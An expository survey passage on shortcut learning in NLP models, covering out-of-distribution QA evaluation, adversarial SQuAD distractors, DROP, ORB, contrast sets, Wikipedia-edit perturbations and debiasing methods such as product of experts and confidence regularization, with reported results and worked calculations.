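To find out what makes a question easy across datasets, Sen and Saffari counted how many of the five models answered each question correctly and compared this with word overlap, the share of the question's words that also occur in the passage. More models answered correctly when overlap was high, except on unanswerable questions, where high overlap led more models to give an answer even though the passage contained none. The models seem to have learned from all five datasets to look for text that resembles the question. This works on many questions from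 a new dataset, so a good transfer score can't show whether a model has learned more than that.

The last column shows a cue that does not carry over to other datasets. Sen and Saffari changed questions such as "Who was the Norse leader" to "Who wasn't the Norse leader" but kept the old answer as the reference, so a low score is good. The SQuAD model almost never repeats the old answer, while the Natural Questions model nearly always does. The SQuAD model can do this without understanding negation, by learning that "n't" means no answer. In SQuAD 2.0, 85% of the training questions with "n't" are unanswerable, because workers often negated a question to make it unanswerable, compared with at most 37% in the other four datasets.

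### Which datasets make good tests

Researchers still use these datasets to measure generalization. *Beyond Position Bias*, a 2026 paper on compressing the text that a language model reads, reports exact match on in-domain and out-of-domain question answering datasets, including SQuAD, NewsQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA and RelationExtraction. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) examined whether a high score on such datasets means that a model avoids shortcuts.

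They took five of the most downloaded models trained only on SQuAD and trained several more themselves. For each of five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question, they split SQuAD's validation set into questions that the shortcut solves and questions that it doesn't. A model's reliance on the shortcut is its relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second. They then ranked the models by average reliance and by exact match on each of five OOD datasets, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

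τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

A value of 1 means that the dataset ranks the models exactly as the shortcut tests do, and 0 means that its ranking is unrelated. TriviaQA reaches about 0.8 and NewsQA 0.75. SQuAD's own validation set, which is in-distribution, reaches 0.70. SearchQA reaches only 0.25 and Natural Questions 0.09, so both match the shortcut tests' ranking less closely than SQuAD's validation set does.

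Even when the overall rankings correlate fairly well, the top-ranked model may not be the most robust. The model that comes first on NewsQA or Natural Questions can rely on shortcuts 23% more than the most robust one. With so few models, differences like the one between correlations of 0.75 and 0.70 mean little, but the low correlations for SearchQA and Natural Questions stand out.

An OOD test can miss a shortcut that also works on the test data. Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on each dataset in turn and measured its reliance on SQuAD's shortcuts. The average drop was 3.2% after training on SQuAD and about the same after NewsQA or Natural Questions, but 15.3% after TriviaQA and 16.2% after SearchQA. This fits the Apple team's experience that the two trivia datasets are poor training data.

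TriviaQA is among the worst of these datasets to train on and the best for exposing shortcuts in a model trained on another dataset. Štefánik and colleagues found no property that explains the training results. They suspect that format explains the test results, since SearchQA's passages contain markers between snippets and Natural Questions has references within the text. A model's score may then depend mostly on how well it handles these markers and references.

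## Reading comprehension tests with altered text or harder reasoning

Researchers can also find out why a model fails by editing only the passage or only the question in items from one dataset.

### A sentence that resembles the question

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) added one sentence to the end of SQuAD passages without changing the questions or answers. In one passage, Peyton Manning is the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl, a record previously held by John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. Asked "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?", an ensemble of BiDAF models correctly answers "John Elway". The ensemble changes its answer to "Jeff Dean" when the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." is added, although that sentence concerns a different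 game and gives nobody's age.

Their procedure, AddSent, writes such sentences in four steps:

1. Change what the question asks. A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, and names and numbers with words that have similar embeddings. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list. Here it is "Central Park".
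3. Combine the two into a statement, using about 50 rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have five crowd workers each repair the grammar, and three more throw out sentences that are still ungrammatical or that contradict the correct answer.

AddSent then tries every surviving sentence on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A variant, AddOneSent, picks a surviving sentence at random without running the model. The table shows F1 on 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set.

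| | Original | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 published models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| ReasoNet ensemble (best on the original) | 81.1 | 49.8 | 39.4 |
| Mnemonic Reader (best on AddSent) | 78.5 | 56.0 | 46.6 |
| BiDAF ensemble | 80.0 | 46.9 | 34.2 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

AddOneSent compares models with people more fairly than AddSent does. AddSent uses the worst of up to five attempts, so a person who makes random mistakes on 3% of attempts would make at least one mistake in five attempts about 14% of the time. On AddOneSent, people lose 3.4 points, while the models lose almost 29.

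The four main models answered some questions correctly before AddSent and incorrectly after it. In 96.6% of these cases, the wrong answer was a span of the added sentence, compared with 27.3% for people. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures and found only one in which the added sentence could be read as answering the question.

Overstability is a model's tendency to treat two sentences with different meanings as if they were the same. Adversarial examples in image recognition usually exploit the opposite fault, in which noise too faint to see changes the model's label. Word overlap explains much of the pattern in reading comprehension. The BiDAF ensemble answered correctly despite the distractor more often when the question repeated a phrase from the original passage. The question shared a four-word sequence with the passage in 41.5% of the model's successes and 21.0%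 of its failures. The model also did better on short questions, where changing one word removes more of the distractor's resemblance to the question. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) reports that, among the models it compares, performance drops least for one that uses WordNet, the source of AddSent's antonyms.

Jia and Liang also used a program to search for any ten words, grammatical or not, that would mislead a model. This procedure, AddAny, cut the average F1 of four models to 6.7%, but it mostly exploited quirks of the model it targeted. Words chosen against a single BiDAF model reduced that model's F1 to 4.8%, while Match-LSTM, another recurrent model, still scored 58.4% on the same passages. AddSent's grammatical distractors exploited a weakness that the models share. When they were chosen against BiDAF, Match-LSTM's F1 fell to 32.7%, not far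 above the 27.3% it scored when AddSent targeted it directly.

Training on distractors helped little once the distractors changed. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on SQuAD plus passages containing the unedited sentences from step 3, and its AddSent score rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. They then changed the list of fake answers and moved the added sentence to the start of the passage. On this version, the retrained model scored 39.2% and the original scored 34.3%. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore last sentences, a shortcut also seen in the inoculation experiments, and to reject a few stock answers.

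### DROP changes the operation

Two 2019 papers with some shared authors are cited as "Dua et al." One introduces the dataset DROP, and the other introduces ORB, an evaluation server that includes DROP among its datasets.

Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) built *DROP* to have questions that can't be answered by copying the nearest matching phrase. They searched Wikipedia for passages full of numbers, mainly history articles and accounts of American football games. Mechanical Turk workers wrote at least twelve questions for each set of five passages. BiDAF tried to answer each question as the worker wrote it, and workers could submit only the questions it got wrong. This produced 96,567 questions.

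In one football passage, Matt Prater of Denver kicks one field goal and John Kasay of Carolina kicks three, from 39, 44 and 42 yards. The question is "Which kicker kicked the most field goals?" To answer it, a reader has to count each player's field goals and compare the totals. BiDAF answered "Matt Prater" instead of John Kasay.

DROP's F1 is stricter than SQuAD's, because an answer with the wrong number scores zero no matter which other words it shares with the reference. When DROP was released, BiDAF scored 27.5% on the test set, QANet 28.4% and BERT 32.7%, while people scored 96.4%. A QANet given only the question scored 8.6%, so the question alone was rarely enough to find the answer.

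These models had all trained on DROP's own training set, so distribution shift can't explain their low scores. Much of the problem is the output format, as it was for the MultiQA models. About 62% of the development answers are numbers, and BERT got an F1 of 14.8% on those, compared with 70.1% on answers that are a single span. Number questions account for about four fifths of the F1 that BERT lost. BERT couldn't train on 45% of the training questions, because their answers don't occur in the passage.

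Dua, Wang and colleagues also built NAQANet, which keeps QANet's way of reading and adds other ways to answer. It can copy a span from the question, choose a count from 0 to 9, or do arithmetic by giving every number in the passage a plus, a minus or a zero and adding up the result. Suppose a passage reports that 25 of a commander's 150 men were sick, and the question is how many were not. The right assignment is

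+150 − 25 = 125

with zero for every other number. NAQANet in fact answered 145 to this question, so it presumably subtracted something else. Overall it scored 47.0%, nearly 19 points more than QANet, and most of the gain came from addition and subtraction. That still leaves almost 50 points between it and people, which the output format can't account for so easily. Arithmetic was involved in 51 of 100 errors that the team examined and counting in 30.

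More recent tests require operations that DROP doesn't cover. *Beyond Facts* (Guo, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) gave models 50 YouTube comments about a new film or song and asked, for example, what share was positive or which topic came up most often. All the models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did far better than guessing, and their answers were more accurate for overall shares than for shares within a topic. But even without the comments, models could often come close to the right proportions from basic facts about the film or song. A good estimate therefore doesn't prove that a model counted anything, much as a hypothesis-only score limits what an entailment score can show.

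### ORB changes the question

*ORB* (Dua, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2019) presents a server that tests a single model on seven datasets: SQuAD (versions 1.1 and 2.0), NewsQA, DuoRC, DROP, Quoref, ROPES and NarrativeQA. Quoref's questions require working out what pronouns and other expressions refer to. In ROPES, the model must apply a passage about causes and effects to a new situation, and NarrativeQA's questions are about summaries of books and films.

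The team also altered questions automatically in five ways:

- Swapped choices: "David Akers or John Potter?" becomes "John Potter or David Akers?"
- New wrong choice: in "1944 or 1945?", another year from the passage replaces the wrong one.
- Rewording: "What did historians compare" becomes "What'd historians compare".
- Implication: the old answer moves into the question. "When did Ribault first establish a settlement in South Carolina?" (1562) becomes "Who established a settlement in South Carolina in 1562?"
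- No answer: another name from the passage replaces the one in the question, so that the passage no longer answers it.

The team read up to 50 altered questions for each combination of dataset and alteration, and aimed to keep the combinations where at least 90% were sound. The new wrong choices didn't produce enough good questions on any dataset. The baseline, NABERT, is a BERT model with added outputs for numbers and for "no answer", trained on all seven datasets together. The table gives NABERT's F1 on the development sets, except for NarrativeQA, which the team didn't alter.

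| Dataset | Original | Reworded | Implication | Choices swapped | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 78.6 | 71.3 | 58.0 | 64.6 | 0.0 |
| ROPES | 49.1 | 19.1 | – | 31.7 | – |
| NewsQA | 45.4 | 33.3 | 34.4 | – | 0.0 |
| Quoref | 42.7 | 42.1 | 44.8 | – | 0.0 |
| DuoRC | 34.3 | 28.9 | 35.2 | 34.2 | – |
| DROP | 23.2 | 21.7 | – | 48.0 | 0.0 |

The first column covers all questions, while each of the others covers only those that a rule could change, so differences between columns reflect both the alteration and the selection of questions. For example, the DROP score is about twice as high with swapped choices because that alteration only works on questions that offer two options, which are much easier than DROP's arithmetic. The SQuAD figure for swapped choices is based on only 16 questions. A fair comparison needs the model's score on the same questions before the change, which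 the paper doesn't report. The 30-point drop on ROPES after slight rewording looks too large to come from selection alone, but the table doesn't provide enough information to confirm this.

NABERT apparently never learned to mark a question as unanswerable, which explains the zeros more simply than confusion over names does. It scored 39.2% on SQuAD 2.0, almost exactly half its score on SQuAD 1.1. About half of the questions in SQuAD 2.0's development set have no answer, so a model that always gives an answer would produce that result. Such a model would score zero on this alteration however well it distinguished between people.

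### Contrast sets change the answer

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) pairs each altered test item with its original. For each of ten datasets, researchers who knew it well, often its creators, made small edits to test items, usually changing the correct answer. An item and its edited versions form a contrast set.

One passage from MC-TACO, a dataset about time, describes Tom Ransome as "now a dissolute alcoholic". The model has to judge whether "every other night" is a likely answer to how often he drinks. It is likely given the original passage, but unlikely after an editor changes the description to say that he keeps very healthy habits. A model that judges only whether people in general drink every other night gives the same answer for both versions, so it gets exactly one right.

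Its accuracy on the pair is 50%, which could pass for partial understanding. Gardner and colleagues therefore also report consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every item right, including the original. If K is the number of sets, and ŷₖᵢ and yₖᵢ are the predicted and correct answers to item i of set k,

consistency = (1/K) Σₖ Πᵢ 1(ŷₖᵢ = yₖᵢ)

The indicator 1(·) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so one wrong answer makes the product for that set zero. The model that ignores Tom's habits scores 0% consistency on such pairs.

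The table shows five of the ten datasets. Scores are F1 for DROP and Quoref, accuracy for BoolQ (yes/no questions) and exact match for the other two.

| Dataset | Model | Original test | Edited items | Consistency | Edits per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | MTMSN | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | 1.5 |
| Quoref | XLNet | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 1.7 |
| ROPES | RoBERTa | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 1.0 |
| BoolQ | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | 4.8 |
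| MC-TACO | RoBERTa | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 |

Consistency isn't comparable across rows, because a larger set offers more chances to fail. Even so, RoBERTa's consistency is highest on BoolQ, where the sets are largest. It gets 59% of those sets entirely right. If its mistakes there were independent, the figure would be about 17%, so the mistakes must cluster in certain sets.

The edits might make the questions harder. The researchers tested one another on two of these datasets, and people lost 6.8 points on Quoref and 3.0 on ROPES, while the models lost about 15 on each. Nobody tested people on the DROP edits, and some of those may well be harder, since one kind of edit added a reasoning step. Others reversed the question, such as changing "shortest" to "longest", or changed the order of two events. MTMSN, a 2019 DROP model with a separate strategy for each type of reasoning, did better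 on the added steps (67.5%) than on the reordered events (47.3%), so longer reasoning isn't its main difficulty. DROP's questions about which event came first usually follow the order of the paragraph, and a model that relies on this pattern would fail when the order changes.

Gardner and colleagues did not use models in the editing, because edits chosen to defeat one model would reflect that model more than the task. They also warn that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power". A failure shows a mistake near the original item, but an expert writes only a few of the many possible edits, so a model with a perfect score could still fail on the others.

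### Edits that nobody made as a test

Test builders may concentrate on changes that rarely occur in practice. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) used real edits to Wikipedia articles. For every article in a dataset's development set, they collected the revision history, found the version of a paragraph that matched the dataset's passage, and replaced the passage with the next version. They kept the question and reference answer the same and required the new passage to contain that answer. They tested 42 models, from fine-tuned encoders to GPT-4o, with nine datasets in all.

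F1 fell only slightly for the 16 encoders, which were fine-tuned on SQuAD. The largest relative drop was 1.0% on SQuAD 1.1 and 1.5% on SQuAD 2.0. On SQuAD 2.0's answerable questions alone, the largest drop was 3.06%.

Wu and colleagues compared 384 SQuAD 2.0 questions that at least one encoder got right before the edit and wrong after it with 384 that all the encoders got right both times. They sorted a sample of the edits by purpose, such as fixing grammar, adding facts or vandalizing the text. The mix of purposes was about the same in both groups, and the size of the edit made little difference. The location of the edit mattered far more. Among answerable questions, the edit left the answer sentence untouched in 71.5% of the successes but only 34.5% of the failures.

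This fits a model that finds its answer by matching words in one sentence, though a careful reader would also need that sentence. Some edits spoil the question. People who read the edited passages from 210 of the failures found the right answer in 86% of them, so roughly one failure in seven may be due to the edit rather than the model.

An edit elsewhere in the passage can still change a model's answer, sometimes correcting it. SQuAD 2.0 has an unanswerable question about a fourth possible source of tumor antigens, on a passage that names only three. BERT wrongly answered with the third source. After an editor expanded the passage's list of cancers caused by a virus, BERT correctly gave no answer, although the list is unrelated to the number of sources.

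### Test sets made from encoder errors

Because the average effect was small, Wu and colleagues collected the failures into two challenge sets and tested newer models on them. For each pair of passage versions, they tried both the earlier and the later version as the original, and kept the order in which more encoders answered correctly on the original but incorrectly on the other version. They then removed every question that no encoder got wrong in this way, which left 234 questions from SQuAD 1.1 and 442 from SQuAD 2.0.

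The table shows relative changes in score on all the SQuAD 1.1 edits and on the smaller challenge set. The first four models are scored by F1. The rest are prompted models, for which Wu and colleagues counted an output as correct if it contained a reference answer.

| Model | All edits | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | −0.6% | −32.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | −0.3% | −11.9% |
| DeBERTa-large | −0.5% | −15.2% |
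| Flan-T5 XL | −1.0% | −11.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.9% | −8.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.4% | −15.6% |
| Falcon 40B | −0.8% | −9.8% |
| GPT-4o | – | −7.8% |

For the encoders, the figures in the second column result largely from how the questions were selected. If an edit turns a model from right to wrong on 30 questions in 1,000 and from wrong to right on 25, its accuracy falls by half a point. A researcher who keeps the 30 and discards most of the 25 will measure a much larger drop from the same behaviour.

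The prompted models had no part in the selection, so chance changes in their answers can't inflate their losses in this way. Their drops are good evidence that they have trouble with some of the same edits as the encoders. The drops don't show how often ordinary editing misleads a language model, and the first column is the better guide to that. They also don't show that GPT-4o is more robust than DeBERTa, because the questions were selected partly on the basis of DeBERTa's mistakes. ANLI had the same problem with the models that its writers set out to fool.

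Some of the difficulty the models share may come from questions that people can't answer either. GPT-4o's drop in score amounts to 17 of 234 questions. If 14% of the challenge set were unanswerable for people, as in the check on SQuAD 2.0, about 33 questions would be affected. Wu and colleagues didn't repeat that check on the challenge sets, so GPT-4o may have no real weakness here.

Wu and colleagues also applied ordinary revisions, without the encoder filter, to seven harder datasets and tested 13 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The average relative loss was 3.9% on BoolQ, 4.7% on HotpotQA and 8.6% on TyDi QA. It was 11% to 13% on three sets of questions that people had written to fool BiDAF, BERT or RoBERTa, and 22.2% on DROP. The researchers conclude that natural edits significantly impair discrete reasoning.

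The DROP figure needs more caution than they give it. Requiring the reference answer to appear in the new passage works reasonably well when the answer is a phrase, but much less well when it is a count. If an editor adds a fourth field goal to a game report, the right answer changes from 3 to 4, but the question is kept if a "3" appears anywhere else in the passage. A model that counts correctly is then marked wrong. The average also covers a wide range of losses, from 7.8% for one small Llama model to 43.2% for an even smaller one.

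### What a failure can establish

| Test | What changes | Correct answer | What a failure suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial SQuAD | An irrelevant sentence | Stays the same | The model takes similar wording for an answer | Ordinary slips, if the test keeps the worst of several attempts |
| DROP | The operation required | Belongs to a new question | The model can't count, sort or calculate | It has no way to output the answer |
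| ORB's alterations | The wording of the question | Depends on the alteration | The model relies on particular phrasing | The rules pick out harder questions |
| Contrast sets | A few words that matter | Usually changes | The model misses what decides the answer | The edit makes the question harder |
| Wikipedia revisions | Whatever an editor changed | Should stay the same | The model depends on the old wording | The passage no longer supports the answer |

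DROP is the only one of these tests with a large training set of its own. Schlegel and colleagues point out that a test with such a training set can also show whether an architecture can learn the skill. QANet was trained on DROP's questions and still couldn't add, because its design had no way to compute a sum. BiDAF's failures on AddSent don't support a similar conclusion about its design.

Tests that keep the correct answer and tests that change it catch opposite faults. A model that always repeats its first answer would lose nothing on Wikipedia revisions or AddSent, but it would get every contrast item wrong where the answer had changed. A model that gives a new answer after every edit would fail the first two tests but be right at least sometimes on contrast sets. A method that improves one kind of score may only have made the model less or more likely to change its answer, so a claim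 of better reading needs both kinds of test.

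## Training methods for narrowing the gap

To improve a model's performance on shifted tests, researchers can change the training loss, the training examples, or the pretrained model they start from. All three depend on counterexamples, the training items on which a cue gives the wrong answer, such as MultiNLI's 261 exceptions to the overlap rule. A new loss can give counterexamples more weight, new data can add more of them, and a better pretrained model may learn more from each one.

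### Taking a known cue out of the loss

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, start with a cue that somebody has already found. They train a small classifier that sees only the cue, freeze it, and then train the main model on the combined prediction

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

Here p is the main model's probability for each label and b is the cue model's. Adding the logarithms amounts to multiplying the two probabilities for each label and rescaling the results to sum to 1, hence the name "product of experts". The cue model is used only in training, and the main model is tested alone.

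Suppose the main model gives entailment, neutral and contradiction the probabilities p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the cue model gives b = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The products are 0.40, 0.03 and 0.02. Dividing each by their sum, 0.45, gives a combined prediction of about (0.89, 0.07, 0.04).

Training adjusts the main model's logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. The gradient of the loss on the logit of label k is p̂ₖ − yₖ, where yₖ is 1 for the correct label and 0 otherwise. If entailment is correct, the gradient on its logit is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 in ordinary training and 0.89 − 1 = −0.11 with the combined prediction. The main model learns little from this example because the cue already makes the correct label likely. If neutral is correct, the cue is misleading, and the size of the gradient on the neutral logit grows from 0.7 to 0.93.

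MultiNLI's overlap pairs show what this does to a whole dataset. For simplicity, merge neutral and contradiction and let the main model start at 0.5 for each of the two labels. In ordinary training, 2,158 pairs push it towards entailment and 261 push it away with equal force, so it learns the overlap rule. A cue model that has learned these frequencies gives entailment a probability of 0.892. Each supporting pair then pushes with a force of only 0.108, and each counterexample with 0.892:

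2,158 × 0.108 ≈ 261 × 0.892 ≈ 233

The two sides cancel, so the main model can't lower its loss by using the overlap rule and must learn some other difference between the two groups. Without the 261 counterexamples, the cue model would approach certainty and the main model would learn almost nothing from these pairs. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) points out this extreme case and the opposite one, in which a cue model that gives every label the same probability leaves the gradient unchanged.

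A simpler method, example reweighting, multiplies each item's ordinary loss by one minus the probability that the cue model gives the correct label. In the example above, the gradient shrinks from 0.5 to 0.10 when the cue is right and from 0.7 to 0.63 when it's wrong. Reweighting works poorly if the cue model's predictions are about equally uncertain for every item, because the weights are then nearly the same. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also propose a "debiased focal loss", which squares the weight and so cuts the first gradient to 0.02.

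Clark and colleagues justify multiplying the main model's probabilities by the cue model's by assuming that, for a given label, the cue is independent of everything else in the input. To test a case where this is false, they added a code for a label to the start of MultiNLI hypotheses and a token to the end that showed whether the code was reliable. When the token marked the code as random, the main model gave the coded label an average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would give it 33%. The main model had learned to lower that label's probability to offset the cue model's influence on the combined prediction.

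Their "learned-mixin" method avoids this by multiplying log b by a weight that the main model computes for each item. Training sometimes drives this weight to almost zero, and the main model then learns the cue itself. A penalty in the loss discourages this, but somebody has to choose its strength.

### Gains on HANS and what they cost

*Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) compared these methods with its own method, confidence regularization, which trains a BERT model normally, then adjusts its probabilities and uses them as targets for a second BERT. The adjustment raises each probability to the power 1 − β, where β is the cue model's probability for the correct label, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the first BERT outputs (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and β is 0.8, the target becomes about (0.47, 0.26, 0.26). If β is 0.1, the first value falls only to 0.87. The second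 BERT therefore learns to be less confident where the cue works, but it still learns from every item.

The table shows accuracy for the smaller BERT trained on MultiNLI. Always answering "entailment" would score 50% on HANS.

| Training method | HANS, Clark and colleagues | MultiNLI, same models | HANS, Utama and colleagues | MultiNLI, same models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.4 | 84.2 | 61.1 | 84.6 |
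| Reweighting | 69.2 | 83.5 | – | – |
| Product of experts | 67.9 | 83.0 | 69.2 | 83.0 |
| Learned-mixin | 64.0 | 84.3 | 64.9 | Little change |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 66.2 | 84.0 | – | – |
| Confidence regularization | – | – | 69.1 | 84.7 |

The best methods raise accuracy on HANS by 7 or 8 points, but product of experts lowers accuracy on MultiNLI by 1.3 to 1.6 points. The ranking of the leading methods is not very reliable, because product of experts had a standard deviation of 2.6 points across five runs by Utama and colleagues.

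Utama and colleagues traced most of the drop in-distribution to the items that the cue model answers correctly. Adding the cue model back at test time restored the lost accuracy on MultiNLI but also brought back the low HANS score. Confidence regularization avoids the in-distribution drop, but about 3 points of its 8-point gain on HANS don't come from information about the cue, because the same two-stage training scored 64.4% without any cue model.

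The gains are also uneven across HANS. With confidence regularization, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 66.5% on the subsequence items and from 57.9% to 67.2% on the constituent items, but only from 72.4% to 73.3% on the overlap items. After debiasing, the model is still far from handling simple sentence structure reliably.

To counter the cues in MultiNLI's hypotheses, the cue model takes only the hypothesis as input. Training with product of experts then raises accuracy on the Hard part of the matched test set from 76.8% to 79.8%, but lowers accuracy on the full matched test set from 84.6% to 82.8%.

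In paraphrase detection, word overlap alone is enough to classify almost 80% of the training pairs in Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a dataset of possibly duplicate questions. BERT trained on QQP correctly classifies only 9.8% of the non-paraphrases in PAWS, whose pairs share most of their words. Product of experts raises this to 49.9%, but accuracy on true paraphrases drops from 96.9% to 71.0%, so some of the improvement must come from answering "not a paraphrase" more often.

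Clark and colleagues also applied their methods to reading comprehension, where the cue model scores each sentence by the words it shares with the question. On AddSent, which adds Jia and Liang's distracting sentences to SQuAD passages, product of experts raised the F1 of an updated BiDAF from 42.5% to 47.2%, and the penalized learned-mixin raised it to 51.8%. In-distribution performance again fell, with F1 on ordinary SQuAD dropping from 80.6% to 78.6% and 75.9%, respectively.

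### When nobody has found the cue

All these methods need a cue model, and someone has to know which features to give it. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) train the cue model without specifying any cues. They noticed that BERT learns simple patterns first. When they added label codes, most of them correct, to 30% of MultiNLI's training pairs, BERT soon scored 100% on test items with correct codes and almost 0% on items with wrong ones.

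One method trains a copy of BERT on 2,000 MultiNLI pairs for three passes and treats the pairs this copy solves confidently as potentially biased. The copy scores only 60% to 70% on the rest of the training data, but much better on pairs that can be solved from word overlap or the hypothesis alone. With this copy as the cue model, reweighting and product of experts gain about 7 points on HANS, roughly the same as with features chosen for HANS.

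The cue model also gets some items right without relying on superficial cues, so debiasing discounts some useful examples. MultiNLI accuracy drops from 84.5% with ordinary training to 80.7% with product of experts. Utama and colleagues recover some of this loss by gradually evening out the cue model's probabilities during training. In *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021) question the assumption that the main model treats the items the cue model can solve in the same superficial way. A stronger model may still learn something else from an item that a weak model can solve.

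### One cue replaced by another

A model can also stop using the cue it was trained to avoid but rely more on another that the training did not target. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, built six datasets with two cues each to test for this. In one of them, BERT has to tell synonyms from antonyms in pairs such as "What the group hate most is the sickness" and the same sentence ending in "illness". The first cue is the verb, where "like" goes with entailment and "love" with non-entailment. The second is a phrase in front of both sentences, "What we think" or "What we believe", which is the same in both sentences for entailments and different for non-entailments.

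Ravichander and colleagues debiased BERT against the first cue only, then measured how often its answers agreed with each cue. A model that ignores a cue should agree with it about half the time. In the synonym task, agreement with the first cue, the verb, fell from 0.90 to about 0.5 under product of experts, so the method worked by the usual standard. The table shows agreement with the second cue.

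| Task | Ordinary | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym or antonym | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Logic with "and" and "or" | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Pronouns that need common sense | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Which first number is larger | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Which sum of five numbers is larger | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
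| Whether a sum is divisible by 7, 11 or 13 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.76 |

Once debiasing stops a model from lowering its loss through one cue, relying on a second, hidden cue is often the easiest option left. Ravichander and colleagues say that debiasing consistently increases reliance on the hidden cue. Reweighting and product of experts do so on all six tasks, but confidence regularization does so on only three.

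Debiasing rarely improved accuracy on test items without either cue. BERT scored about 50% on the pronoun and divisibility tasks before and after debiasing, even when the training data contained only the targeted cue. Removing a shortcut can help only if the model is able to learn the task itself.

These datasets are artificial, with at most two cues that are independent of each other, so the results don't show how often a MultiNLI model switches cues. They do show that a model can improve on a test for one cue without understanding more. As Ravichander and colleagues added more wrong labels, models trained with reweighting or product of experts relied more on the second cue. A mislabeled item often looks like a counterexample, and both methods give counterexamples extra weight.

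### Editing the data and collecting harder questions

Adding counterexamples changes the training data but not the loss function. *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases* (2020) points out that changing the balance of a known cue requires knowing how the cue behaves. Human editors can change an item's meaning without a list of cues. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked people to make the smallest edits that would change a text's correct label. A model then trains on the original and edited versions together. Words shared by both versions can't explain the change of label, so cues based on them become less useful.

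Training examples can be edited in much the same way that Gardner and colleagues edited test examples to make contrast sets. Models trained on both the original and edited versions did well on both, while models trained on only one did badly on the other. Because the same kind of editing produced the training and test items, this result doesn't establish that the gains transfer to other datasets.

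*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2022) reports mixed results for this approach. The people who edit the examples change only some of the features that matter. If they mostly turn contradictions into entailments by removing "not", a model can learn to attend to negation and neglect numbers, places and word order. The edited data can also strengthen existing spurious correlations. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama and colleagues argue that asking people to follow specific rules is expensive and may limit the size and variety of the data.

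Adversarial collection, the approach behind ANLI, can also supply training questions for reading comprehension. For *Beat the AI* (2020), Bartolo and colleagues collected questions that BiDAF, BERT or RoBERTa got wrong. Models trained on these questions did well on questions collected without a model, but less well when the training questions had been written to fool a stronger model. RoBERTa also learned from questions written to fool BiDAF, a much weaker model.

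### Hypotheses written by language models

Language models can produce examples far more cheaply than people can. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions Bowman and colleagues gave SNLI's workers. Each model wrote hypotheses for the same third of SNLI's training premises, 133,629 pairs in all. When the researchers trained BERT on the hypotheses alone, it scored between 86% and 96% on the model-written data, compared with 72% on SNLI.

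The trouble is repetition rather than bad labels, at least for GPT-4. In a sample of 300 pairs, Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. But "swimming" occurs 16,281 times in GPT-4's hypotheses, 92% of them in contradictions. If it appears at most once per sentence, about a third of GPT-4's contradictions contain the word. A simple classifier with only ten words as features scores above 60% on each model's hypotheses, while on SNLI it barely beats always guessing the most frequent label.

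Some of the repeated words come from the prompt. "Someone" and "catch", which are among Llama's strongest cues for neutral, both appear in the prompt's example of a neutral hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues had suspected that SNLI's instructions primed its human workers in a similar way.

Hypotheses written by models can contain the same kinds of artifacts as those written by people. A hypothesis-only BERT trained on SNLI scores 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, much better than on SNLI itself. Adding such data to SNLI without filtering would strengthen cues that SNLI already has. Proebsting and Poliak deliberately tested unfiltered output, so their figures don't apply to datasets whose makers check and select the examples.

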